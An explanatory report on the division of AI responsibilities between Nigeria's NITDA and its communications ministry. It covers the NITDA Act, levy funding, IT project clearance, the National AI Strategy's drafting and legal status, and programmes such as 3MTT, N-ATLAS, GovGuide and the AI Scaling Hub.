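# NITDA and Nigeria's Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy: who does what on AI

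## The agency, the ministry and the law that connects them

The National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) is the Nigerian federal agency that plans, develops and regulates information technology. It works under the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy. Both have had a part in Nigeria's National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy, and the digital economy bill in the National Assembly would give NITDA power to regulate AI.

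Bosun Tijani became minister in August 2023 and still held the post on 3 November 2026, when *FG laying solid AI foundation for businesses to thrive* (Jeremiah, 2026) reported his remarks to the Oxford Global Think Tank. NITDA's chief executive is its Director-General, Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, whom newspapers often call Kashifu Inuwa. At a technology event in Kano, he announced a federal target of 95% digital literacy by 2030, according to the news report *Nigeria* (allAfrica, 5 November 2026).

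NITDA is one of about seven main agencies under the ministry, by the count in TechCabal's *NITDA emerges as Nigeria’s digital super-regulator under new bill*. Three of the others matter for AI:

- The Nigerian Communications Commission (NCC) regulates telecommunications.
- The Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) enforces the Data Protection Act 2023.
- Galaxy Backbone, a government company, runs the federal government's IT infrastructure.

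The rest are the postal service, a fund for universal telecoms access and a satellite company. All seven fall under one ministry, so an overlap between NITDA and the NCC falls within Tijani's portfolio.

### What NITDA may do alone, and what needs the minister

The NITDA Act, in force since 24 April 2007, legally connects the agency to the ministry. Laws of Nigeria's text of the *National Information Technology Development Agency Act* (2007) never mentions AI, but its definition of information technology includes "all forms of technology used to create, store, exchange and use information", which easily covers AI.

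Section 6 lists NITDA's functions. The broadest is to create a framework for planning, researching, standardising, monitoring and regulating information technology in Nigeria. Others are to write guidelines for electronic government, advise public and private bodies, support research, propose legislation and carry out any other duty NITDA thinks necessary. Section 32 allows the agency's board to make any regulations it considers necessary to give effect to the Act, and does not require ministerial approval.

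Under section 17(4), a person or company that ignores NITDA's guidelines and standards commits an offence, and section 18 sets the punishment for a first offence at a ₦200,000 fine, a year in prison or both. (At the exchange rate TechCabal used in November 2025, ₦200,000 is about $140.) NITDA must work with the Standards Organisation of Nigeria on enforcement. As an example of how the agency can use its powers, Osazuwa, Akinmodun and colleagues (2025), in *TMT 2025*, cite its code of practice for internet platforms, which covers online harms such as disinformation. NITDA issued that code under its existing functions, so it could presumably issue AI guidelines the same way, without waiting for the digital economy bill.

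The minister's powers lie mostly in appointments, money and general policy.

| Matter | Who acts | The minister's part |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the Director-General (s. 8) | President | None in the text |
| Removing the Director-General (s. 11) | President | Recommends removal |
| Appointing the board's chairman and ordinary members (s. 2) | President | Recommends them |
| Making regulations (s. 32) | Board | None in the text |
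| Yearly budget estimate (s. 22) and annual report (s. 23) | NITDA | Receives them, by 30 September and 30 June |
| Borrowing (s. 25) | NITDA | Gives general authority |
| Designating information technology parks (s. 19) | Minister | Makes the order |

NITDA's board has "overall control" of the agency, and the communications ministry has one of the board's 19 seats, so on paper the agency is fairly independent of the ministry.

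Under section 31, the minister may give NITDA or its Director-General directives "of a general nature or relating generally to matters of policy", and they must comply. The minister clearly could use this power to order NITDA to write an AI policy or to prioritize Nigerian languages in its AI research. It is much less clear that he could order the agency to approve a particular contract or punish a particular company, since neither order would be general. His practical influence may be stronger than this legal power, because he can also recommend the Director-General's removal.

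Section 34 of the Act defines "Minister" as the minister responsible for science and technology, but NITDA's *Mandate* page lists the agency under the "supervision and coordination" of the communications ministry, using the ministry's name from before "Innovation" was added. Most likely, the definition describes a portfolio, and supervision moved when governments reassigned responsibility for information technology. Even so, anyone who wanted to challenge a directive from Tijani could cite the definition.

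Section numbers can differ between copies of the Act, so readers looking up these sections should check which copy they have. The contents list in NITDA's *National Information Technology Development Agency Act 2007* (2007) puts ministerial directives at section 26, while the Laws of Nigeria text puts them at section 31.

### The money, before and after January 2026

Until the end of 2025 NITDA had its own tax. Section 12 of the Act required telecoms companies, internet companies, pension managers, banks and other financial institutions, and insurers to pay 1% of their profit before tax into the National Information Technology Development Fund if their turnover reached ₦100 million a year. The fund could also receive grants, gifts and money from the National Assembly. The board managed it, and NITDA could spend the money on salaries, running costs, property or any of its functions.

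The *Nigeria Tax Act, 2025* abolished that levy from 1 January 2026. Section 196(4) deletes the clause that imposed it, the section on collecting it and the list of companies that paid it. Section 59 replaces it with a single 4% development levy on the assessable profits of all companies except small and non-resident ones. Half of the new levy goes to the Tertiary Education Trust Fund and 8% goes to NITDA's fund. Legal commentary on Mondaq also lists the NITDA levy among those replaced.

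NITDA's 8% share of the 4% levy equals 0.32% of assessable profits, compared with 1% of pre-tax profits under the old law, but the new levy applies to far more companies. The two laws measure profit differently, so the comparison is rough, but NITDA would receive about as much as before if the total profits subject to the levy were a little over three times the old total. The result depends on what companies actually pay, and the first year of collection is not yet over.

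Every body that shares in the levy must now submit its income and expenditure to the National Assembly for appropriation. The 2007 Act required NITDA only to send a yearly estimate to the minister, which it must still do. NITDA has therefore lost some control over its main earmarked income to the legislature, while the ministry has gained no new control over the money.

### Clearing a ministry's IT project

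NITDA's most direct power over other parts of government is project clearance, which requires federal bodies to get the agency's approval before they spend on IT. The rule is older than the Act. Techeconomy traces it to a government circular of 18 April 2006, with enforcement starting only in December 2016. Abdullahi has credited clearance with saving more than ₦300 billion, a figure that comes from the agency itself. *FG invests N4.5trn in IT in three years* (Nnamani, 2026) reports Abdullahi's estimate that Nigeria invested over ₦4.5 trillion in IT between June 2023 and June 2026.

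The law gives this practice limited support. Section 6 does not expressly empower NITDA to approve or reject another body's project; it refers to frameworks, guidelines, coordination and monitoring. In a 2017 statement that IT Pulse reported, NITDA relied on section 6 together with the circular, and warned that a breach was an offence. The offence covers "a person or body corporate", and it is not clear that a ministry is either.

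The current rules draw on the authority of institutions more powerful than NITDA. The Guardian Nigeria's *NITDA takes IT project clearance campaign to accountant general, others* reports that the agency presented a revision of its 2018 guidelines to the Accountant General, the Auditor General and the federal procurement bureau. Abdullahi signed the final version in April 2026. NITDA's *Guidelines for Clearance of Information Technology Projects by Federal Public Institutions* (2026) invoke procurement law and the Auditor General's constitutional powers. A permanent secretary probably finds the threat of an audit query more credible than that of a ₦200,000 fine.

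Suppose a ministry wants to buy an AI system for ₦150 million to sort applications for a benefit. The process runs like this:

1. The ministry hires a firm from NITDA's list of licensed assessors. The firm examines the case for the project, its fit with other government systems, its security, its plan for handling risks, its use of Nigerian suppliers and its compliance with a list of laws and standards.
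2. The ministry applies online. NITDA's *IT Project Clearance (ITPC)* page asks for a registration form with the scope and budget, plus the proposal, a justification and feasibility studies.
3. NITDA reviews the file within 10 working days. It looks at whether the project suits the ministry's mandate, duplicates another project, connects with existing systems and has local after-sales support. If NITDA asks for more information, the ministry has three to five working days to supply it, and may face rejection if it is late.
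4. NITDA rejects the project or issues a clearance certificate.
5. Because the cost is above ₦100 million, a licensed firm also checks quality throughout the project and reports to NITDA within seven days of completion. NITDA then issues a second certificate.

Projects from ₦10 million up to ₦100 million still need clearance, but NITDA does the quality checks itself, with the institution. Below ₦10 million (about $7,000), the ministry needs neither clearance nor quality checks.

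NITDA could stop the ministry from buying a benefit-sorting system that another department already has, or from choosing a foreign vendor with nobody in Nigeria to maintain it. NITDA's *IT Project Clearance* page also lists up-to-date technology as a criterion. The guidelines' annex includes the Data Protection Act, the national cloud policy, international security standards and NITDA's own framework for testing software. *NITDA's new framework and the future of Nigeria's digital ecosystem* (Agaka, 2026) describes a NITDA framework with standards for software design, secure coding, testing and certification before deployment.

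None of the instruments in the annex is specific to AI. The annex omits the National AI Strategy and has no standard for training data, for error rates across languages or groups of applicants, or for explaining a refusal. NITDA may still ask about these things, since it reserves the right to evaluate further and the assessors' checklist is open-ended. But an assessor could tick every listed item without learning how often the system wrongly rejects applicants.

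The closest legal basis is section 37 of the Data Protection Act, which limits decisions made solely by automated processing when they have serious effects on a person. Checking compliance on paper before a purchase is a weak test of whether that right is protected, and the NDPC is responsible for enforcing it. Glory Chidera Madueke, in allAfrica's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (2026), argues that neither contracts nor clearance can replace public servants who know how to test an AI system. That seems right, since the timetable's ten working days are enough to review a file but leave very little time to test a model.

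The design leaves two more gaps. First, quality assurance ends with the project, but the supplier of an AI system may keep changing the model for years. The guidelines cover "enhancement" of a system, but a ministry would be unlikely to see an unannounced update at no extra charge as a new project. Second, the contractor may not inspect its own work, but it hires the firm that does, which puts that firm in an awkward position.

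The guidelines apply to any organisation that the federal government established or owns, including Tijani's ministry, so NITDA clears the IT projects of the ministry that supervises it.

### AI work before August 2023

Isa Ali Pantami, who signed the 2017 clearance statement as NITDA's Director-General, later became minister, and Tijani succeeded him. While Pantami was minister, NITDA gained its AI arm, the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR). Technology Times (2024) dates the centre to November 2020, credits Pantami with leading the effort and repeats his description of it as "the first of its kind in Africa".

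NCAIR is part of NITDA rather than the ministry, despite Pantami's role. *National Centre for AI and Robotics* (2025), an entry in the policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists NITDA as the responsible organisation and the centre as one of the agency's "special purpose vehicles". NCAIR works on AI, robotics, drones and connected devices in Abuja's Wuye district, where it has a digital fabrication workshop and shares a complex with NITDA's office for supporting innovation. The entry describes its job as research and practical application and mentions no regulatory powers of its own.

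The ministry then directed NITDA to develop a national AI policy, according to a separate OECD entry, which cites the agency's functions under the 2007 Act as background. Section 31 allows for this arrangement, in which the ministry sets the task and the agency drafts the policy, though the entry does not cite that section. NITDA opened an online consultation in August 2022, asking for contributions on how to get the most from AI while limiting its risks. When the OECD last updated the entry in January 2023, seven months before Tijani took office, the consultation was still the only policy instrument listed.

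## Who leads the National AI Strategy

Nigeria's National AI Strategy is the federal government's five-year plan for AI. There are two accounts of who leads it. In the first, the ministry leads and NITDA carries out the plan. *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, names the ministry as the responsible organisation and NITDA as "a key implementing body". Nigeria's national contact point submitted the entry in April 2026, so it is about as close to an official answer as exists.

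In the second account, NITDA runs the strategy. ITEdgeNews' *Federal Government Commits to Indigenous AI Development*, a February 2026 report of a speech by Abdullahi, describes the strategy as "driven by NITDA". The phrase is the reporter's, not a quotation from Abdullahi, so it is weaker evidence than the OECD entry. It does have some basis, because NITDA was already consulting on a national AI policy in 2022 and its AI centre, NCAIR, did a good deal of the later work on the strategy.

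### The white paper of August 2023

The ministry took over the drafting in the month Tijani became minister. He posted a white paper, "Co-creating a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Nigeria", on Twitter. ITPulse's *Nigeria to leverage NITDA’s existing structure for National AI strategy* (2023) reported that the ministry would build on NITDA's existing work and bring in top AI researchers of Nigerian descent from around the world.

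Most of the paper, as ITPulse described it, explains how the ministry looked for those researchers:

1. The team collected 1,349 AI publications from Nigerian institutions and almost 300,000 leading AI articles published worldwide between 2018 and 2023. Listing each author separately gave about 1.2 million records.
2. It trained two machine-learning models to recognise Nigerian names, using about 116 million names from 14 countries. About 9 million of those names were Nigerian.
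3. The first model cut the records to 71,778 and the second cut them to 14,798. Removing duplicates left 8,473.
4. The team dropped authors with only one publication, which left 1,060 people. It ranked them with an index similar to the h-index, a common measure of how many well-cited papers a researcher has, but adjusted for citations and experience.
5. From the top 145, it picked the 100 most likely to be of Nigerian descent.

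The white paper reports accuracies of 95.34% and 97.40% for the models. These figures are less impressive than they sound because fewer than 8% of the names were Nigerian. If the test names had the same mix, a model that labelled every name foreign would have been right about 92% of the time. The team could easily spot a name wrongly included in a list of 145, but the models might have left out a good Nigerian researcher with an English or married surname.

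### The workshop of April 2024

The ministry hosted a four-day workshop from 15 to 18 April 2024 to write the strategy, and Tijani attended in person. More than 120 people took part, including researchers, technology companies and civil society groups, according to the ministry's own statement, FMCIDE's *Dr. Tijani Wraps Up Artificial Intelligence Strategy Workshop* (2024) (FMCIDE is the ministry's abbreviation). The statement lists eleven supporting organisations:

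- **Nigerian public bodies:** NITDA, NCAIR, the NCC, Galaxy Backbone and the Universal Service Provision Fund.
- **Companies:** Google, Meta and Microsoft.
- **International and philanthropic organisations:** UNESCO, the United Nations Development Programme and Luminate, a foundation.

NITDA was therefore one of many supporters of an event that the ministry convened. At the closing dinner, the ministry also announced a relaunch of NCAIR with help from the technology company Cisco, although the centre belongs to NITDA.

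Participants split into eight working groups, on subjects such as talent, infrastructure, ethics and safety. Each group set goals, chose initiatives to meet them and drew up a roadmap. According to the method section of the draft that followed, the roadmaps had timelines, performance indicators and "process owners" responsible for specific initiatives.

### The draft of August 2024

The draft, FMCIDE's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), does not include those decisions. Its one-page "Implementation Plan" has headings for governance and coordination, milestones and timelines, monitoring and evaluation, and funding, but no text under any of them. None of the draft's 32 numbered initiatives names a responsible body. For example, it proposes national high-performance computing centres without specifying whether the ministry, NITDA, NCAIR or Galaxy Backbone should build them.

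The draft points to the ministry as the main author. In the acknowledgements, the ministry thanks NITDA for its support, alongside Lagos Business School, the non-profit Data Science Nigeria, the NCC and Galaxy Backbone. The draft also traces the idea of a strategy to the ministry's October 2023 strategic plan rather than to NITDA's 2022 consultation, although it mentions elsewhere that calls for a national AI policy go back to 2022.

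A law firm's note on Mondaq (2024) instead says that the ministry released the draft but NCAIR and NITDA co-created it, with support from private bodies. The draft gives some support to this account too, since it asks readers to send comments to NCAIR at a NITDA email address.

Much of the disagreement stems from whether people treat NCAIR as the ministry's centre or NITDA's, which determines whom they credit with its work. The draft says that the ministry "has a dedicated" AI centre, and a few pages later that NITDA's own roadmap established it. NITDA has the better claim, because the centre is formally part of the agency.

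Neither NITDA nor the ministry could carry out the draft strategy alone, because it calls for tax breaks for AI infrastructure and changes to school curricula, which other parts of government control. In TechCabal's *Why Nigeria’s AI future depends on politics, not just policy* (2025), the technology lawyer Timi Olagunju argues that only a presidential mandate and a national governance framework can make AI a true economic priority. He is probably right about initiatives like these, since Tijani's power to issue directives under the NITDA Act covers only NITDA.

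### The launch and the published text

Tijani announced the launch of the strategy in Lagos on 15 April 2025, at the unveiling of the Nigeria AI Collective, a network of people and organisations working on AI that was to support implementation. *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity* (Ozibo, 2025) quotes Yinka David-West, the dean of Lagos Business School, as saying that the strategy had 12 goals and 34 initiatives. The government had finished its consultations in January, but the final text did not appear until 19 September, five months after the launch.

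Sources differ on who published that text. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology policy worldwide, records it as a ministry release. Chukwuyere Izuogu, a lawyer whom the strategy lists as a contributor, says that NCAIR released it in collaboration with NITDA and the ministry (*Making AI Accountable Data Protection Pathways in Nigeria’s National AI Strategy*, 2026). NCAIR hosts the file on its website, which may explain the difference.

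The closing pages of NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, as published in September 2025, credit two people by role: Tijani for "conceptualisation" and Olubunmi Ajala, NCAIR's national director, for "modelling". They also list 151 contributors, including three from NITDA and one from the ministry, compared with seven from Huawei and eight from Data Science Nigeria. The list is poor evidence of who led, because it records whom the government consulted. The two credits by role are more useful, and they suggest that the minister set the direction while the head of NITDA's AI centre did technical work.

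The basic design changed little between the draft and the final version:

| | Draft, August 2024 | Final version, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024–2028 | 2025–2029 |
| Structure | 5 pillars, 12 objectives, 32 initiatives | 5 pillars, 12 goals, 34 initiatives |
| Skills target | 70% of workers aged 16 to 35 | The same |
| Jobs target | Unemployment down by five percentage points | The same |
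| Lead body | None named for implementation | The ministry, according to the OECD entry |
| NITDA's role | Thanked for its support | "Key implementing body", according to the OECD entry |
| Funding | A heading with no text | No explicit budget lines, according to a 2025 review of African AI policy |

The clearest change from the draft was a one-year delay in the dates. The ethics expert group and the proposed independent AI regulator both remained.

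The division of labour is still very general. The OECD entry gives the ministry the lead and NITDA implementation, but doesn't match either role to particular initiatives, deadlines or sums of money. NCAIR's *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story* (2026), a compilation of AI activity since the workshop, adds two more bodies. In its preface, Olubayo Adekanmbi calls NCAIR a "key institutional anchor" and says the AI Collective has had "an important coordination and execution role". Adekanmbi coordinates industry and startups for the Collective, so he is partly describing his own work. He credits Tijani's leadership with starting the process and does not mention NITDA separately from NCAIR.

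The Collective is not a government body. Luminate gave $1.5 million for its launch, according to the same compilation. If Adekanmbi's account is right and the Collective is coordinating the strategy, part of the job that the OECD entry gives to NITDA depends on a foundation's money.

This fits the findings of a report on the state of AI policy in Africa, which called funding the strategy's weakest area, according to Nairametrics' *Funding gap threatens Nigeria’s AI growth despite strong implementation* (2025). The report found that the strategy had no explicit budget lines or projections and relied on external partners. The draft itself had rated a funding shortfall as a high risk. In November 2026, Tijani described private investment as essential for turning the government's reforms into jobs and businesses, according to Jeremiah.

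The deadlines are also loose. The draft gives the skills target no date of its own. In ITEdgeNews' report of his speech, Abdullahi set the date at 2030, a year after the strategy ends, and the target was 70% of the workforce rather than 70% of young workers. The broader target may just be the reporter's shorthand, but it would be much harder to reach.

### Adopted, but not law

Digital Policy Alert lists the strategy as "adopted" on 19 September 2025. On 26 March 2026, Emenike (2026) reported from a conference in Lagos that the strategy was ready for rollout, with final approval from the National Assembly expected "in the coming weeks". Tijani told the conference that it was "no longer a draft".

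Both statements can be accurate because they concern different steps. The tracker's entry is based on the ministry's publication of the text as a "living document" and classes it as an executive act. A ministry can publish a strategy without a vote in the legislature, but creating new legal duties would require the National Assembly to pass a bill and the President to sign it.

It is less clear what the Assembly was supposed to approve. Emenike wrote that the strategy would provide legal and regulatory backing for AI, which sounds more like legislation. One likely explanation is that the minister or the reporter confused the strategy with the digital economy bill, which was already before the Assembly and which Abdullahi had linked to AI governance in his speech a month earlier. Another possibility is a resolution endorsing the strategy, but that would have been a political gesture and would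 not have made the strategy enforceable.

The approval does not seem to have come. In June 2026, *Ambition without architecture* (Ochube, 2026) still warned of the harm that the absence of binding AI legislation would cause. The best evidence is *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026), a Digital Policy Alert report covering events up to July 2026. It calls the strategy "non-binding" and says that Nigeria has no AI-specific law. Its survey of the National Assembly's work lists several AI bills, but no bill or motion to approve the strategy. It also describes NITDA as the ministry's arm for implementing IT policy, which agrees with the OECD entry.

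So a company or a ministry that ignores the strategy breaks no law by doing so. Parts of it could still become binding by other routes:

- Tijani could direct NITDA to follow the strategy, using his power over general policy under section 31 of the NITDA Act. That would bind the agency and nobody else.
- NITDA could write parts of it into guidelines or regulations under its existing powers.
- The National Assembly could put parts of it into an act.

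NITDA's guidelines for clearing federal IT projects omit the National AI Strategy, so a federal body can get an AI system cleared without showing that it fits the strategy.

The strategy says that data governance should follow the Data Protection Act, but Izuogu thinks it gives too little detail on how the Act applies to those who build AI systems and those who use them. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic model may decide why and how to process patients' data, while the supplier processes the data on its behalf. The Act gives these two roles different duties. Izuogu wants the strategy to apply this distinction to AI, and suggests new legislation or amendments where guidance is not enough. The Act already binds both organisations regardless of what the strategy says, so the problem he describes is mainly a lack of clarity.

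### From policy to implementation

In 2026 Abdullahi stood in for Tijani at a workshop in Abuja on standards for information technology. He told the audience that Nigeria had finished developing its strategy and was moving from policy to implementation. Tech and Biz reported three lines of work:

- guidelines and regulatory frameworks, with safeguards for the use of AI
- data classification, to provide clean and reliable data for training AI systems
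- wider use of cloud services by public institutions

In the report, he gave no dates or budgets for any of the three. All of them fall within NITDA's normal work of setting IT standards and guidelines. The occasion matched the first account quite well, since NITDA's head spoke for the minister about work that NITDA would largely do.

Some of that work had started earlier. In October 2025, weeks after the strategy's publication, NITDA said that Nigeria was developing its AI governance framework with innovators and startups (Akintaro, 2025, *AI strategy*). NCAIR's compilation also lists a draft NITDA code of practice for AI. Buza and Taha describe NITDA's AI Transformation Roadmap of March 2025 as an 18-month plan for using AI inside the agency, with targets of halving document processing time and getting 80% of staff to use AI tools.

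The ministry has received most of the public credit. Esene wrote in *Nigeria's AI Moment* (July 2026) that the ministry was laying the foundations for an AI boom. Esene had signed the 2024 workshop statement for the minister's office, so this account is not neutral.

Nobody has yet published a measure of how much of the strategy the government has carried out. According to the OECD entry, a monitoring mechanism exists and an evaluation is still to come. NCAIR's compilation reports more than 700,000 people reached by AI training and $1.85 billion in investment commitments, but many of the projects it lists are private or foreign. In the foreword, Tijani warns readers not to attribute every activity in the compilation to the strategy.

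## Talent schemes, language models and joint announcements

According to Akintaro, Abdullahi said in October 2025 that the ministry's roadmap guides NITDA's initiatives. If the two bodies work that way, the ministry should announce programmes and NITDA should run them. One way to test this is to check who announced, funded and ran each of seven programmes, and who reports the results. The ministry announced five of the seven, but NITDA's part in delivering those five is much harder to find.

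### Three million technical talents

The ministry launched the 3 Million Technical Talent scheme (3MTT) in late 2023 to train three million Nigerians in fields such as software engineering, data science and cybersecurity. The scheme ran under the minister's office in partnership with NITDA, according to *Nigeria Jubilee Fellows Programme (NJFP) Places 3000 Fellows* (2024), a United Nations Development Programme press release.

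NITDA's role in that partnership is less clear. The scheme's website sits on NITDA's domain. *Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, CCIE*, an official biography that Japan's development agency, JICA, posted for a conference, credits Abdullahi with leading the scheme, while Esene, the minister's media adviser, credits Tijani. NCAIR's compilation of AI activity lists private companies and training providers as partners in carrying it out. Most likely the minister's office directs the scheme, NITDA does some of the administration and outside firms do much of the teaching.

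Much of the money announced for 3MTT is foreign or private. The Airtel Africa Foundation committed ₦1 billion, and the European Union and UNDP co-funded paid internships. In March 2026 the EU and Denmark pledged another €11 million, according to UrbanGeekz's *Nigeria’s 3MTT Gets $12.9M Boost to Train 3 Million Tech Workers* (2026).

Tijani announced the results of the pilot phase on 20 January 2026, as Godfrey (2026), in *1.8 million Nigerians in digital skills pipeline as 3MTT enters scale-up phase*, and TechAfrica News' *Nigeria’s 3MTT Programme Trains Over 135,000 Citizens, Enters Scale-Up Phase* (2026) both reported:

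- more than 135,000 people trained, in three cohorts
- learning resources for more than 300,000 others, through community platforms
- 15,000 job opportunities
- 1.8 million people in the "pipeline"

The 135,000 people trained are 4.5% of the target. Even if everyone in the pipeline finished, the total would be about 1.9 million. According to Leadership, a Nigerian newspaper, the scheme had selected 30,000 fellows, then 270,000, then 90,000. That makes 390,000, nearly three times the number trained. Some of the others may have dropped out or still been studying, and some may be among the 300,000 who used the community platforms.

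Launch Base Africa's *Nigeria's Tech Paradox* (2026) calculates a placement rate of 11% from the 15,000. Even that may be too high, because the ministry's term was "job and career pathways", which are not necessarily jobs. NCAIR's compilation attributes the same 15,000 to both 3MTT and the Jubilee Fellows Programme, the EU and UNDP scheme behind the internships, so the training may not account for all of them.

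Launch Base Africa's sceptical article relies on the ministry's numbers without auditing them. Condia's *FG launches 3MTT impact challenge to track jobs outcomes* reports that the government has since set up a 3MTT Impact Challenge to measure how training leads to jobs. That is the right thing to measure, though the government would still be checking its own programme. Jeremiah reported that in November 2026 Tijani was still describing three million as a target.

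### Google's grant and NITDA's literacy target

Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, gave ₦2.8 billion (about $2 million at late-2025 exchange rates) for AI training. The ministry announced the grant, but the money went to Data Science Nigeria, the non-profit that had helped with the strategy. The OECD's *AI Talent Development* (2025), a policy database entry, lists the ministry as the responsible organisation and doesn't mention NITDA.

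The grant probably paid for DeepTech Ready, a course in advanced AI skills that Google.org supports and Data Science Nigeria delivers. NCAIR's compilation reports more than 16,500 participants in its text and more than 20,000 on its summary page, without explaining the gap. Nor is the compilation independent. Its content lead was Olubayo Adekanmbi, who founded Data Science Nigeria, and its technical editor was Olubunmi Ajala, who advises Tijani as well as heading NCAIR. (Google.org's separate ₦3 billion commitment involves other partners, including FATE Foundation and CyberSafe Foundation.)

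Digital Literacy for All, by contrast, is a NITDA scheme with NITDA's own target of 95% digital literacy by 2030. Abdullahi's biography lists it among his main initiatives but doesn't give a funder or the number of people reached. To know whether it has met the target, NITDA would have to define digital literacy and then survey the population, because a count of trainees would not show what share of Nigerians are digitally literate.

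### N-ATLAS

N-ATLAS is a set of AI models for Nigerian languages. Tijani announced the project in April 2024, at the dinner that closed the strategy workshop. He said it was developed by Awarri, a Lagos startup, "in partnership with NITDA and DataDotOrg", according to Peoples Gazette's *Ministry partners Cisco, others to boost digital economy*. 3MTT fellows were to help collect the data. Thousands of Nigerians later recorded their voices on Awarri's LangEasy platform with 3MTT's support, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria wants an AI that speaks like its people* (2025).

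The ministry launched the models in New York in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. The release had four speech-recognition models and one text model, covering Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. Tijani added Ibibio to the list in November 2026, but the first release had no Ibibio model.

Accounts of who built N-ATLAS differ. The ministry's launch statement, FMCIDE's *Nigeria Launches Landmark AI Model Powered by Awarri*, names Awarri but neither NITDA nor NCAIR. TVC News, a Nigerian broadcaster, reported that NCAIR built it with partners including Awarri. The most detailed evidence is the model's documentation, Awarri's *N-ATLaS-LLM*, hosted on NCAIR's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It names Awarri as "technical maintainer and custodian" and the ministry as overseer, in collaboration with NCAIR. Its suggested citation lists Awarri and NITDA as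 authors. So Awarri probably did most of the engineering, while NITDA and its AI centre, NCAIR, supported, hosted and helped oversee the work. The documentation doesn't name a funder.

Nobody trained the text model from scratch. Awarri started with Llama-3 8B, a model from Meta with eight billion adjustable values, and fine-tuned it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples:

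1. The team gathered existing instruction data, translated some of it with Google Translate and OpenAI's models, and generated more from Nigerian web sources such as Punch and BBC Pidgin.
2. People checked and cleaned samples of the translations.
3. The team trained the model on about 318,000 examples in English and 200,000 each in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, or roughly 392 million tokens (pieces of words) in all.
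4. Human raters scored its answers out of five.

The average scores were 4.21 for English, 3.98 for Hausa, 3.87 for Igbo and 2.69 for Yoruba. The Yoruba result is poor for a model meant to serve Yoruba speakers, and Awarri acknowledges that it needs work. The Hausa result is hard to interpret. It rests on only 140 evaluations, with a perfect 5.00 for usefulness, 3.72 for accuracy and 1.11 for "bias/fairness". The documentation does not explain whether a low bias/fairness score is good or bad.

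N-ATLAS has a better-documented result than most of the seven programmes, since anyone who accepts the terms can download the model and test it. It isn't open source in the usual sense, because the licence limits each organisation or project to 1,000 active users over 30 days. Anyone who needs more must get a commercial licence from Awarri and the ministry. A snapshot of the Hugging Face page showed 259 downloads in the previous month.

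A later regional project, ATLAS Umoja, aims to share data and expertise on African languages. Awarri is one of its partners, according to GSMA, the mobile operators' association.

### GovGuide Nigeria

GovGuide Nigeria is a chatbot that answers questions about government services, by voice or text, in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. The ministry launched it on 21 May 2026 at an event for a Meta report on the company's economic impact. The chatbot draws on material from more than 35 federal ministries and 60 agencies, according to Apolitical's *Two audiences, two tools*, and its priority users include people in rural areas and people who cannot read well.

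TechCabal's *Nigeria launches Meta-backed AI chatbot for government information access* (2026) reported that Meta built the chatbot, with the ministry, NCAIR and a Nigerian company, Publica AI, as partners. But in FMCIDE's launch statement, Meta's head of public policy said that Publica AI built it on Meta's models. Her account is more convincing, because she would have had reason to claim the work for Meta if Meta had done it. The statement does not specify what NCAIR contributed as a partner.

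N-ATLAS covers the same four languages, and the ministry hoped it would be used in governance, among other areas, yet the GovGuide statement credits only Meta's models. Publica AI could have used N-ATLAS, which is also a version of Llama, but then the ministry would have missed an obvious chance to mention it.

The ministry called the chatbot "fully operational" but named no funder and published no cost or usage figures with the launch. It is also unclear where people can use it. The ministry's statement mentions only the web, while ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria unveils AI public services platform* adds WhatsApp, which could matter a great deal for the rural users the ministry has in mind. It would be useful to know how many people use GovGuide in each language and how often its answers are wrong.

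### Following the $7.5 million

The Nigeria AI Scaling Hub is meant to bring AI tools that have worked in pilots to the whole country. The $7.5 million commitment to the hub that made headlines in June 2026 had been made a year earlier.

- **June 2025:** the ministry and the Gates Foundation signed an agreement, which Akintaro (2025), in *FG signs $7.5 million agreement with Gates Foundation*, reported on 3 June.
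- **August 2025:** Lagos Business School hosted a workshop to plan the hub's work.
- **November 2025:** the Gates Foundation made a grant that appears to be for the hub.
- **June 2026:** Tijani inaugurated the hub on the 26th and opened a competition, the Scaling AI for Development (SAID) Challenge.

The ministry and the foundation jointly announced the same $7.5 million commitment twice, so counting the announcements separately gives an incorrect total of $15 million.

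The Gates Foundation promised "up to" $7.5 million over three years for the AI Scaling Hub, according to FMCIDE's *Nigeria Launches AI Scaling Hub in Collaboration with Gates Foundation*. The foundation's grant record, *Pan-Atlantic University Foundation* (2025), shows $4,625,024 over 35 months for a national platform to scale AI in health, agriculture and education. The recipient supports Pan-Atlantic University, which includes Lagos Business School. The record doesn't name the hub, but its details match very closely. The remaining $2.9 million or so may come through other grants, or the foundation may never spend it, since $7.5 million is only a ceiling.

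Tijani said the $7.5 million would cover technical assistance, computing infrastructure, policy support and partnerships (Oluokun, 2026, *Nigeria inaugurates AI scaling hub, unveils $7.5m fund for public sector innovation*), so startups would not have the full sum to share. NCAIR's compilation also mentions grants and mentoring but doesn't give the share for either.

Lagos Business School runs the Nigeria AI Scaling Hub. Applicants to the SAID Challenge use the school's website, and Galaxy Backbone hosts the shared computing, according to Onyemachi (2026), in *NAISH*. NITDA's visible role is small. Abdullahi presented his agency's own AI roadmap at the planning workshop, according to TechAfrica News' *Nigeria AI Scaling Hub Charts Strategic Roadmap for National AI Integration* (2025).

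An earlier plan gave NITDA a larger role. In April 2024 Tijani announced a similar computing pilot, also at Galaxy Backbone, with processors worth more than $2 million from 21st Century Technologies. Researchers and startups were to get access through NCAIR, whereas under the 2026 arrangement they go through the hub. In November 2026 Tijani still described shared computing as something the government was establishing.

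The hub had no results to report at the inauguration because the challenge had only just opened for applications. Two months earlier, NCAIR's compilation had listed the "$7.5M AI Scaling Hub Fund" among its key highlights. Tijani set a better standard at the launch. THISDAY's *Gates Foundation Pushes AI for National Devt* (2026) reported that he wanted to judge success by whether AI makes a farmer more productive or helps a teacher reach more learners, rather than by the number of partnerships announced. To show that it meets that standard, the hub would have to measure farmers' productivity and the number of learners teachers reach before and after it introduces a tool.

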